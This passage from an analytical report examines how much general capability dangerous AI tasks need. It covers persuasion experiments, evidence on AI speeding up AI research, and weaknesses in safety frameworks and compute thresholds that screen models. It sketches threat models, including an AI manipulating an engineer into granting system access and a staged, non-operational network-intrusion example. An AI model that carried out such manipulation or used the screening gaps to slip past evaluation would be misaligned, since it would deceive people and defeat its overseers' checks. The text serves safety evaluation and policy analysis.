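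Manipulating one chosen person probably requires much more general capability. Suppose an AI wants an engineer to give it access to a company's systems. It might have to keep up a false identity for months, remember everything it has said, notice suspicion and judge when to ask for the first favour. A single mistake could end the attempt, and there may be no second engineer to try. The participants in these experiments talked to strangers, while the engineer has colleagues and friends who can warn him. Hackenburg and colleagues say that the effect of repeated conversations still needs testing. Participants in *Talk2AI* (2026) had four weekly conversations of ten turns each, still far short of months of deception.

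### The model's ceiling or the task maximum

In their first study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that single messages from general-purpose models could move opinions by at most about 12 points. In their second, they estimated that a conversation with the best combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points. These limits could come from the models, in which case more capable models will do better. But they could also be close to the most that any persuader could achieve, if people won't change their minds much further in ten minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories of communication that imply such hard psychological limits.

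In the 2026 human results, even the coached debaters moved opinions by just under 10 points, while the AI moved them by about 13 on the same issues. The humans were limited by how fast they could read and type. Someone who had only their figures might mistake that limit for a limit on how far such a conversation can move opinions. The models may have a similar limit of their own that nobody has noticed.

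A better result on the same task proves that the earlier limit was not the task maximum. Proving that no better result is possible is much harder. It would help if models of different sizes and training all stopped at the same score. The reward model's smaller effect on commercial models may be a sign of such a maximum, since these models were already more persuasive. But Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the models' replies may have been too similar for choosing among them to help much. The two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, so they can't both have been at the maximum.

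The AI's lead over people also depended on participants' starting views. It was 8.7 points among those who began fairly opposed to the policy but 3.7 among those who began fairly supportive, perhaps because supporters had less room to become more supportive. If most people in a test already agree, an excellent persuader and a mediocre one will get similar scores.

The task maximum also depends on how much time the persuader has. Over months, cults and fraudsters have persuaded some people to give up their savings or break with their families. The maximum for long manipulation must therefore be far higher than for a short conversation, at least for some people, so a plateau in ten-minute conversations is almost no evidence of how persuasive a more capable model could be with more time.

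## AI research: expert at the parts, not yet at the whole

Unlike winning someone over in a conversation, AI research involves many very different tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a six-phase scheme from Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and experiments, building code and datasets, running the training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. A model can be expert at one phase and poor at another, much as small models could detect a software flaw in the right piece of code but not write an exploit for it.

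AI that speeds up AI research is a safety concern because it also brings forward every other dangerous capability and leaves less time to prepare. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Most of the evidence on how close this is comes from companies reporting on themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell the models they report on, and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public.

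### Research tasks with a score

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system. The model has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, while Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

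Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a speedup of real training, because the figure depends on how much the starting code can be improved. The comparison with a human researcher is more informative, though it doesn't show how far the researcher would get in a month.

The task suits specialised investment because the goal is fixed in advance, a computer can score every attempt, and the model can keep trying. Expert level lies between Opus 4's result and Mythos Preview's, so reaching it requires no more general capability than Mythos Preview has. It could require much less, since nobody has reported giving a weaker model a search program built for this task.

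A second experiment from April 2026 left more to the AI. Anthropic had a group of agents (models that use tools to work through a task on their own) study an AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000 in computing.

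The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells. A method can therefore score extremely well on the chosen measure but be of limited use elsewhere, and somebody still has to notice when this happens.

### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions whose answers a computer can't score. They took one central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is receiving an unfamiliar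 kind of data.

For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, rented chips and access to the web. It could start more copies of the model and send its drafts to AI reviewing tools. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

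The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled the authors' own early ideas.

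But the agents tested those hypotheses on small datasets that were artificial or hand-picked, and dropped the hypotheses after the first bad results. The agent with the question about personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the step from a few failed attempts to this conclusion "a huge leap". Both graders also found the writing hard to follow.

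A copy of the model reviewed the agents' drafts over about fifteen rounds and never accepted one. It raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have started again. Both agents had more than half of their model budget left when they finished.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could provide the missing score. A developer could then train a model on research judgement much as on chess. But both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer recognises good research or rejects everything.

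Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the papers were bad enough that a little bias would hardly have changed the verdict. When the team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, most of the same failings appeared, although this agent spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in AI research.

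So Opus 4.8, roughly as released, can do the engineering of a research project but can't carry out the whole project at expert level. The study is weaker evidence about the best that a model of its general capability could do, because the team used a general-purpose scaffold and didn't try to train the model for research.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested models on the small decisions that are also part of research judgement. From its researchers' sessions with Claude between January and March 2026, it picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour. Each model saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was given the session's outcome, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred the proposals of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time,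 and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had gone wrong, which makes the human easy to beat. It ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. A model that wins 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second would win half of all decisions only if the researcher had gone wrong in about 68% of them (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 ≈ 0.50). A researcher who went wrong that often would make little progress. The result does show that newer models are better at spotting a wrong turn, which could help a researcher who wants a second opinion.

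### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But by OpenAI's own figures, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention.

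That figure covers only successful tasks. If agents succeeded at 80% of such tasks, they completed fewer than 40% without help. An intervention could be anything from a brief correction to a rescue, so the figure doesn't show how much expertise people had to add. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. That fits with people still making the decisions, but choosing a project also takes far fewer words than programming it.

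Anthropic has a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, called "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at this level or the one below, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was fully autonomous.

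Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's own work is risky. Even a perfect index would show only who does the work. A laboratory that handed 26% of its tasks to AI could speed up enormously or hardly at all, depending on which tasks they were.

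### The slowest part sets the pace

Suppose a research project takes ten days, and AI can do eight days' worth of the work ten times as fast. Those eight days shrink to 0.8, while the other two stay as they were. The project now takes 2.8 days, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast, far short of ten. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

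Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In the example, even an AI that did its share instantly would make the project only five times as fast. The remaining two days of work already account for 71% of the new total, so speeding up the automated tasks further would save little time.

Anthropic reports that code review has become a bottleneck for its own staff, because models write code faster than people can review it. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. OpenAI also expects the least automatable tasks to become the bottleneck, and names computing power as another limit.

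In August 2026, Anthropic still stated in a public document that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a less certain estimate, centred just below two. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then provided an outside estimate of the overall pace, based on Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the main result was that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI.

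The table compares this with other measures of how much AI has sped up work at Anthropic. The figure for code comes from the company's filing for its share sale, as reported by Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, and the employees' estimate from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

| What the figure measures | Increase | Compared with | Who produced it |
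|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the training code in the fixed test | about 52 times | the starting code | Anthropic |
| Code added per engineer per day, July to September 2026 | over 45 times | 2024 | Anthropic |
| Employees' productivity with the best internal model | about 12 times | working without AI | Anthropic's employees, in informal polls |
| Pace at which the models improve | about 2 times | March 2024 to October 2025 | METR |

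The gains shrink as the measure gets broader, though the rows have different baselines and the first three have their own faults. For instance, more code is not necessarily better code, and METR considers the employees' estimates very weak evidence. Still, an evaluator who saw only the first row would expect a much larger speedup in AI research than the doubling METR found. By Amdahl's law, a laboratory would get a doubling if AI did 56% of the work ten times as fast and the rest took as long as before.

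Even the doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so the models may have improved less at messier work. In the published report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

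Amdahl's law makes the doubtful assumption that the mix of work is fixed. When experiments become easy to run, a laboratory can run twenty ordinary ones in place of a single well-chosen one. Anthropic argues that AI mostly advances this way, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. On that view, much of the judgement that models lack is less necessary than it seems, as long as there are enough chips to run the experiments.

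The law also assumes somebody does the slow part well. If an AI takes over that part and does it badly, the project may produce nothing, however quickly the rest goes. This is roughly what happened to the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested, which ran hundreds of competent experiments on a question they had already given up on.

### People can supply the missing parts

A laboratory's researchers can choose the questions and leave the programming to agents, just as an expert biologist can supply what a sequence model lacks. METR found that most of the acceleration at Anthropic came from using AI in this way, as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a response from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. By his account, METR concluded that AI on its own can't yet make the most important contributions to training a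 model, but thinks the pace could still accelerate further. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

AI may therefore become dangerous well before it reaches expert level at the whole job. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised an earlier risk report by Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. After the November assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had probably already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* records that experts who met at Georgetown University in July 2025 disagreed about how likely such an acceleration was, but they met before most of the evidence above existed.

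Here too, how much general capability the AI needs depends on who is using it. Anthropic's researchers are among the best in the world at judging which experiments are worth running, and they have the chips to run them, so a model that only programs well is enough to speed them up. The same model would do much less for a small group without their judgement or computing power, so a rival that copied it would not automatically get the same speedup.

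But relying on human direction limits how fast a laboratory can work. If choosing questions and judging results made up a fifth of the work, and people kept doing it at their present speed, research could never go more than five times as fast as it does now. To exceed that limit, AI would have to get better at that work too. Anthropic suspects that "research taste" is just another skill that models lack for a while and then acquire, like explaining why a joke is funny. It also admits that more data and computing power may not be enough to produce such judgement, in which case further progress would require a new idea.

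## Safety frameworks that screen models by general capability

A developer who has just trained a model has to decide how thoroughly to test it for dangerous skills. Thorough tests take a lot of people and time. The trial of novices in a biology laboratory, for example, took 153 participants and eight weeks. Many AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find one. Some let a developer skip the thorough tests when a model's general capability is low, which is safe only if the dangerous tasks require more general capability than the model has.

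### METR's template

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is an example draft for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones. A developer who adopts it may presume that a model is safe, at least from catastrophic risk, under three conditions:

- The model scores below a set limit on every one of several general benchmarks, which cover knowledge, mathematics and programming.
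- It scores below a set limit on every one of several cheap benchmarks for particular dangers.
- Nobody has specially trained it on chemical or biological data, such as DNA sequences.

A single score over its limit ends the presumption, even if the model's average is low. This makes it harder to miss a model that is much stronger in one area than in others. DeepSeek Coder 33B, for instance, had a low ECI, but a similar model could still exceed the limit for programming.

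METR leaves the limits blank and lists reference scores to help developers choose them. These are the ones for the hazard benchmarks:

| Danger | Benchmark | Human experts | Best model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 79% | 73.1% (o1-preview) |
| Biological weapons | BioLP-Bench (laboratory procedures) | 38.4% | 33% (o1) |
| Cyberattacks | eyeballvul (flaws in software) | not given | 14.1% (Claude 3 Opus) |
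| Automated AI research | LiveCodeBench (programming) | not given | 48.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

The template sets the hazard limits well below the level of both the human experts and the reference models. This margin matters because a model can be dangerous before it reaches expert level, especially in hacking.

All the reference scores are from 2024. The template describes its limits as below the best models of early 2024, but OpenAI released o1-preview and o1 late that year. A developer who based limits on the highest score in each row would therefore set them looser than the template describes.

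Once any of the conditions fails, stricter measures take effect, including much more thorough tests. The developer looks for tasks that a model must be able to do before it can do the dangerous one, then tries to show that its model can't do them. A single failed attempt isn't enough to show this, so the developer has to try what a malicious person with a full copy of the model might try, such as fine-tuning, better scaffolds, extra tools and several copies of the model working together.

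The developer repeats these tests for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better methods, so twice the computation with methods twice as efficient counts as a fourfold rise. The developer also repeats the tests at least every six months, because people keep finding ways to improve a model after its training. METR cites a survey by Davidson and colleagues, which found that most such techniques raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would. One new technique could therefore improve a model by more than a fourfold rise in effective compute would, and the developer might not retest the model for six months.

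### The logic of the three conditions

The conditions on hazard scores and training data make sense only if specialised investment can bring the threshold for at least one dangerous task below the limits on general scores. If the limits were at or below the threshold for every dangerous task, no model under them could reach a dangerous level, however much specialised investment anyone added, and the other conditions would be pointless.

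The hazard benchmarks can reveal specialised training that a developer has already done, but only if they measure the relevant skill. Evo 2 and other sequence models can't read questions, so they would fail every benchmark in the template. Only the condition on training data would flag them. METR adds that biological design tools may need tests that the template doesn't cover.

The template has no such condition for other kinds of special training. For cyberattacks, it relies on the general benchmarks and a hazard benchmark such as eyeballvul, which tests whether a model can find flaws. Exploiting flaws is a different skill, so a small model trained almost entirely on writing exploits might pass the screen. OpenAI's work with GPT-OSS-120b suggests that such a model would be hard to train, because training on hacking puzzles barely improved GPT-OSS-120b, but OpenAI used only 264 puzzles.

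The template offers even less protection against persuasion. It doesn't list persuasion among its dangers, so unless developers add it themselves, only the general benchmarks could stop a persuasive model from passing. The small Llama model that matched an older GPT-4o at persuasion had a large model choosing its replies, so it isn't a clear example of a weak system that would pass. But developers know what they have trained a model to do, and extending the condition on training data to hacking and persuasion would take almost no effort.

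A more serious weakness is that thorough attempts to bring out a model's abilities come only after it has failed the screen. For the screening benchmarks, the template requires such attempts only if the developer includes tests of agents. In the additive toy example, a model with G = 45 scored 55 as released and could reach 85 with more investment. If the limit were 60, the model would pass, and nobody would find out that it could reach 85. The only protection is to set the limits low enough to allow for whatever users might add, but the template leaves these limits blank.

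The reference scores come from the leading models of early 2024, which people used for years without a known catastrophe, so a weaker model seems unlikely to cause one. But the general capability needed to cause serious harm can fall as people publish better scaffolds and datasets, so a model of 2024 quality may be more dangerous with the tools of 2026 than with those of 2024.

Raising the limits to keep up with the leading models would be worse, because being somewhat less capable than the best model is reassuring only as long as the best model isn't dangerous. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* stated that the company had so far been confident its models were safe to release because of their limitations, and that this would soon change. A year later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking skills.

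### Comparison with a model that someone has already tested

METR's template also lets a developer argue, in some cases, that a model lacks a dangerous capability because it is less generally capable than a model that has already been fully tested. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this a relative capability assessment. The developer can show that the new model is weaker than one that was safe without safeguards, or that it is about as capable as one that was safe with safeguards, provided the developer adds similar ones. The Forum considers such an assessment usually sufficient for models behind the frontier.

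The argument is valid under the definitions used here. If model A can't reach a dangerous level with any feasible investment, then neither can a model B with less general capability, because the ceiling never falls as general capability rises. In practice, each part of this can go wrong:

- The tests may have shown only how well A performed with the investment it happened to have. Its ceiling may be higher.
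- More investment may be feasible for B. If A is available only through its developer's website while B is an open-weight model, users can retrain B in ways that nobody outside the company could retrain A.
- A may lack knowledge that B has. O'Brien and colleagues removed dangerous biology from a model's training text with almost no effect on its general scores. If A were a model like that, an unfiltered model with slightly lower general scores could know far more about biology.

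Comparing models in the relevant field, as well as on general capability, helps account for gaps in specialised knowledge. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes a rule of this kind from G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 presumes that its model is below a danger threshold if the model does worse on relevant benchmarks than another organisation's model that is definitely below the threshold.

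The Frontier Model Forum recommends benchmarks that correlate strongly with broader capabilities, and most pairs of tests do correlate strongly with each other. But it warns that a model can improve in a narrow, risky area while its general scores stay the same. For example, a model that gains a new way to help with laboratory work may need thorough testing even if it is below the frontier on general benchmarks. The Forum also considers comparisons on general benchmarks less reliable near a danger threshold, where a small rise in a score may reflect a large step towards the threshold.

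The EU has a stricter version in its Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's appendix on "similarly safe or safer" models lets a developer compare a new model with one whose risks already count as acceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks and have no known difference likely to increase the risk. The developer must also know the older model well, including its design and safeguards. A company that compares its model with a competitor's closed one, as G42's rule permits, would often lack that knowledge.

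### What companies commit to

Companies differ in what prompts them to look more closely at a model. Most of these rules come from METR's collection of December 2025, and the newer Anthropic rule comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026):

| Company | What leads to a closer look |
|---|---|
| Magic | a score above 50% on LiveCodeBench |
| Naver | three months, or sooner after a sixfold rise in performance |
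| Anthropic, May 2025 | a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of other improvements |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | release of a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has analysed |
| OpenAI | a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't cover |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | a new frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance |

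Magic, a company that builds coding models, has the simplest rule. Its limit is a coding score just above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in METR's template. Once a model exceeds that limit, Magic has to prepare tests for hacking, AI research, self-replication and potentially biological weapons. A coding score is a reasonable warning sign for hacking but a much worse one for biology. This may do little harm at Magic, but the rule would be a bad one for anyone who trains models on biology.

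Anthropic's current policy no longer includes the fourfold rule. The company now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model in between. The policy has no numerical threshold for "significantly more capable".

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy relied on a safety margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute. In the policy's published history, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish that margin, and that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. In 2024 it also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed attempts to bring out a model's abilities.

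Outsiders with access to the figures could have checked whether a model had four times the effective compute, but they can't check a judgement that it is not "significantly" more capable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken partly from aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and vague or discretionary wording was a common fault. The paper covers only what companies had put in writing, and it predates Anthropic's latest rewrite of its framework. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, which gives companies a reason to avoid commitments that anyone could prove they broke.

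OpenAI's rule depends on how dangerous a model is predicted to be, so it can cover a model with modest general capability. It also covers smaller models that OpenAI has trained to imitate larger ones, if they are unexpectedly capable, and decisions to release a model's parameters or let users fine-tune it. Those decisions let outsiders invest more in specialising the model, so OpenAI is right that they can prompt a new assessment of an old model.

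Before release, OpenAI runs inexpensive tests as proxies for the actual danger. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, some of these tests can help rule out that a model has reached a new danger threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users may eventually get out of a model. A low score can therefore rule out that the model has reached the threshold only if it leaves a wide margin, and OpenAI says it adds safety margins.

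Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now includes an earlier stage, called "Tracked Capability Levels". According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels lead to assessment and safeguards proportionate to the risk once it becomes significant, before a model reaches a critical level.

xAI has used numbers of a different kind. In a draft framework, xAI (2025) gave 15% as an example of a limit on the Virology Capabilities Test, where expert virologists average 22.1%. The best models had already scored 35.4% by January 2025. By August 2025, xAI's condition for release was that a model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This measures how often a model refuses, so a very capable model can pass, and someone who removes the refusals gets all of its knowledge. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence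 Framework* (2026) does list capabilities with both harmless and harmful uses, such as hacking, among the behaviours it covers.

### Limits on computing power

Lawmakers have often preferred to screen models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, which is even easier to measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a much lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's law on frontier models also uses 10²⁶.

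A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and its developers trained it on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, so its training took roughly

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about twenty times the American limit for biological models but a fiftieth of the limit for general ones. Like METR's template, the order therefore had a general screen with an exception for biology but none for hacking or persuasion.

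The total computation used to train a model is a poor measure of how much specialised training it has had. Fine-tuning typically adds less than 1% to the original computation, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations would usually stay below 5.05 × 10²⁴, even if fine-tuning made it far better at a dangerous task.

Gupta and Reddie (2026) make a broader objection in *The LLM Mirage*. The mirage is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into building it. They point out that Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of parameters on small, cheap computers. Another example is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a system to recognise radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. A threshold of 10²⁵ training operations would miss such systems.

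Both are good examples of dangerous tasks that require almost no general capability. Recognising a radar in a photograph resembles the tasks that specialist systems do very well, because it has a fixed kind of input, a known right answer and plenty of training examples. But the American order was mainly about hacking and about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and neither example shows that a small system can do the work those require.

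Gupta and Reddie also mention DeepSeek-R1, which its Chinese developer trained on chips that complied with American export controls. R1 was among the strongest models of early 2025, yet its underlying model, with 37 billion parameters in use at a time and almost 15 trillion tokens of training text, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a third of the EU's limit. R1 shows that better methods can get around a limit on computing power, but it is a large general model, so it is not evidence for small specialist models.

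### The case for a cheap screen

Gupta and Reddie would define a weapon by its effects and test systems directly for the relevant capabilities, using up-to-date benchmarks. That would be a better measure of danger, but somebody has to decide which systems to test first. The amount of computing power used in training is useful for this because a developer knows it before training begins, and a model can't lower it by refusing to answer or deliberately doing badly. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) gives the usual reason for screening, which is to identify highly capable models early without burdening the developers of weaker ones.

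Suppose 1,000 new models appear in a year and testers have time to examine 20 thoroughly. Ten of the models are dangerous. Eight of those are among the 20 with the most general capability, and the other two are small specialists. Testing 20 models at random would find 0.2 dangerous ones on average, while testing the 20 most generally capable would find eight. Screening by general capability is therefore very useful for deciding which models to test. But if a regulator then declared the other 980 models safe, it would be wrong about two of them, and people might stop looking for them.

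Questions about special training would probably identify some of the specialist models that developers build openly, but they won't identify a combination of models that each pass alone. For example, one model might supply the ideas and another the practical details. The Frontier Model Forum describes this weakness in what it calls bottleneck assessments, which test a model for specific skills whose scarcity is now a barrier to severe harm. Any screen that scores models one at a time shares it. The questions also won't identify an open-weight model that someone downloads after it has passed and trains further at home. That person files no report, so the developer has to allow for such training when it sets the limits.

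## How an evaluator can estimate the general capability a task needs

A developer who adopts METR's template still has to decide how low to set its limits on general scores, which requires an estimate of the threshold for the dangerous task. An evaluator can make this estimate in six steps. Each step involves a choice, and most of the likely mistakes make the estimate too high, which is unsafe.

In an invented example, an evaluator wants to know how much general capability a language model needs before a criminal with ordinary programming skills and $5,000 can use it to take over a company's computer network. All the figures are also invented.

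### 1. State the dangerous level as an outcome for a named user

The claim that an AI model "helps with hacking" is too vague to test. An evaluator has to specify both the harmful outcome and who is trying to cause it, because the difficulty depends on the person. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a harmful outcome to a gate and a person's resources and expertise to a ladder. The gate's height represents how hard the outcome is for that person to reach, not how bad it would be. A state starts with most of its ladder built and a novice with very little, and AI can add some of the missing rungs.

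The outcome that is easiest to measure may be the wrong one. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 34% of the group with the model would have. Yet the laboratory trial of 153 novices found no significant effect of model access on whether they finished the work. An evaluator who counts a good written plan as dangerous will get a much lower capability threshold than one who counts only finished work.

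In the hacking case, the outcome is control of a simulated company network in 50% of attempts. That threshold is a convention, and it may be too high, since a criminal can keep trying.

### 2. Split the task into stages and find those the model has to do

The criminal has to choose a target, find a flaw, write an exploit, spread from the first machine to the rest of the network, and collect the money. He can choose the target and collect the money himself. Free software finds known flaws, and a cheap model can look for others. But he can't hire an exploit developer for $5,000, and no other person or tool within his reach can write the exploit or spread through the network, so the model has to be good enough to do both. A gang with its own exploit developer would need the model only to spread through the network, so the general capability the model needs would be lower or the same.

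Some stages require something no model can supply. CSIS's examples include enriched uranium and a trusted audience for propaganda. If the user has no other way to get these, no amount of general capability is enough, and guarding the uranium makes more sense than screening models.

Evaluators may go wrong by dividing the work as a person would. In 2022 the OECD asked computer scientists to judge whether AI could do tasks from vocational exams. Kalamova reports in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* that some of them thought a job analysis written for people might not suit machines. They also warned that a system can manage each step of a task but still fail the whole task because errors build up. Evaluators should therefore test the remaining stages in sequence as well as one at a time.

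### 3. Rate what each stage demands

Ratings can indicate which abilities a stage requires before anyone runs a model on it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced a method for this, called ADeLe, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Eleven of ADeLe's 18 scales are for abilities such as logical reasoning, five are for fields of knowledge, and two are for how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person. Each question gets a level from 0 to 5 or more on every scale. For example, a child's puzzle that asks where Sally will look for her marble after Anne has secretly moved it might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for working with numbers.

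Each level has a written description with three examples. GPT-4o used these to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and agreed on a level for each question. The average agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and theirs was 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

Models are rated on the same scales. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question demands 4.

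Zhou and colleagues then trained a small statistical program for each of 15 models to predict which questions it would get right, using only the 18 levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a question the model got right received a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The average was 0.84 for new questions from tasks used in training, 0.81 for tasks left out of it and 0.75 for whole benchmarks left out. A version of Llama they had fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the questions' text did just as well on familiar tasks, but worse on unfamiliar ones.

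A test for a dangerous task will usually be a new benchmark, so 0.75 is the figure that matters here. Given one success and one failure, the program rates the failure as more likely to succeed about a quarter of the time. *ADeLe*, an article from Microsoft, whose researchers helped develop the method, claims about 88% accuracy on new tasks. That figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which was measured on tasks used in training and is not the share of predictions that were correct. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been right 71% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.5.

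The first version of ADeLe is limited for the hacking case because it covers only text, includes few tests in which a model acts over many steps, and has too few questions that are hard for the best models. Still, if its ratings showed that writing an exploit demanded level 5 in logical reasoning and computer science but almost nothing in history or understanding people, a developer might be able to leave out most of the abilities that the task barely uses. Zhou and colleagues also found that a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, while training in step-by-step reasoning improved reasoning even in models with 7 billion parameters. A stage that demands reasoning may therefore need a smaller model than a stage that demands wide knowledge, unless the user can look up the facts.

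ADeLe's levels predict how well general language models do on a task, because those are the models Zhou and colleagues tested. The levels are not a minimum of general capability that every system must meet. A hard chess problem would get a high level for logical reasoning, but AlphaZero can solve it with no general capability.

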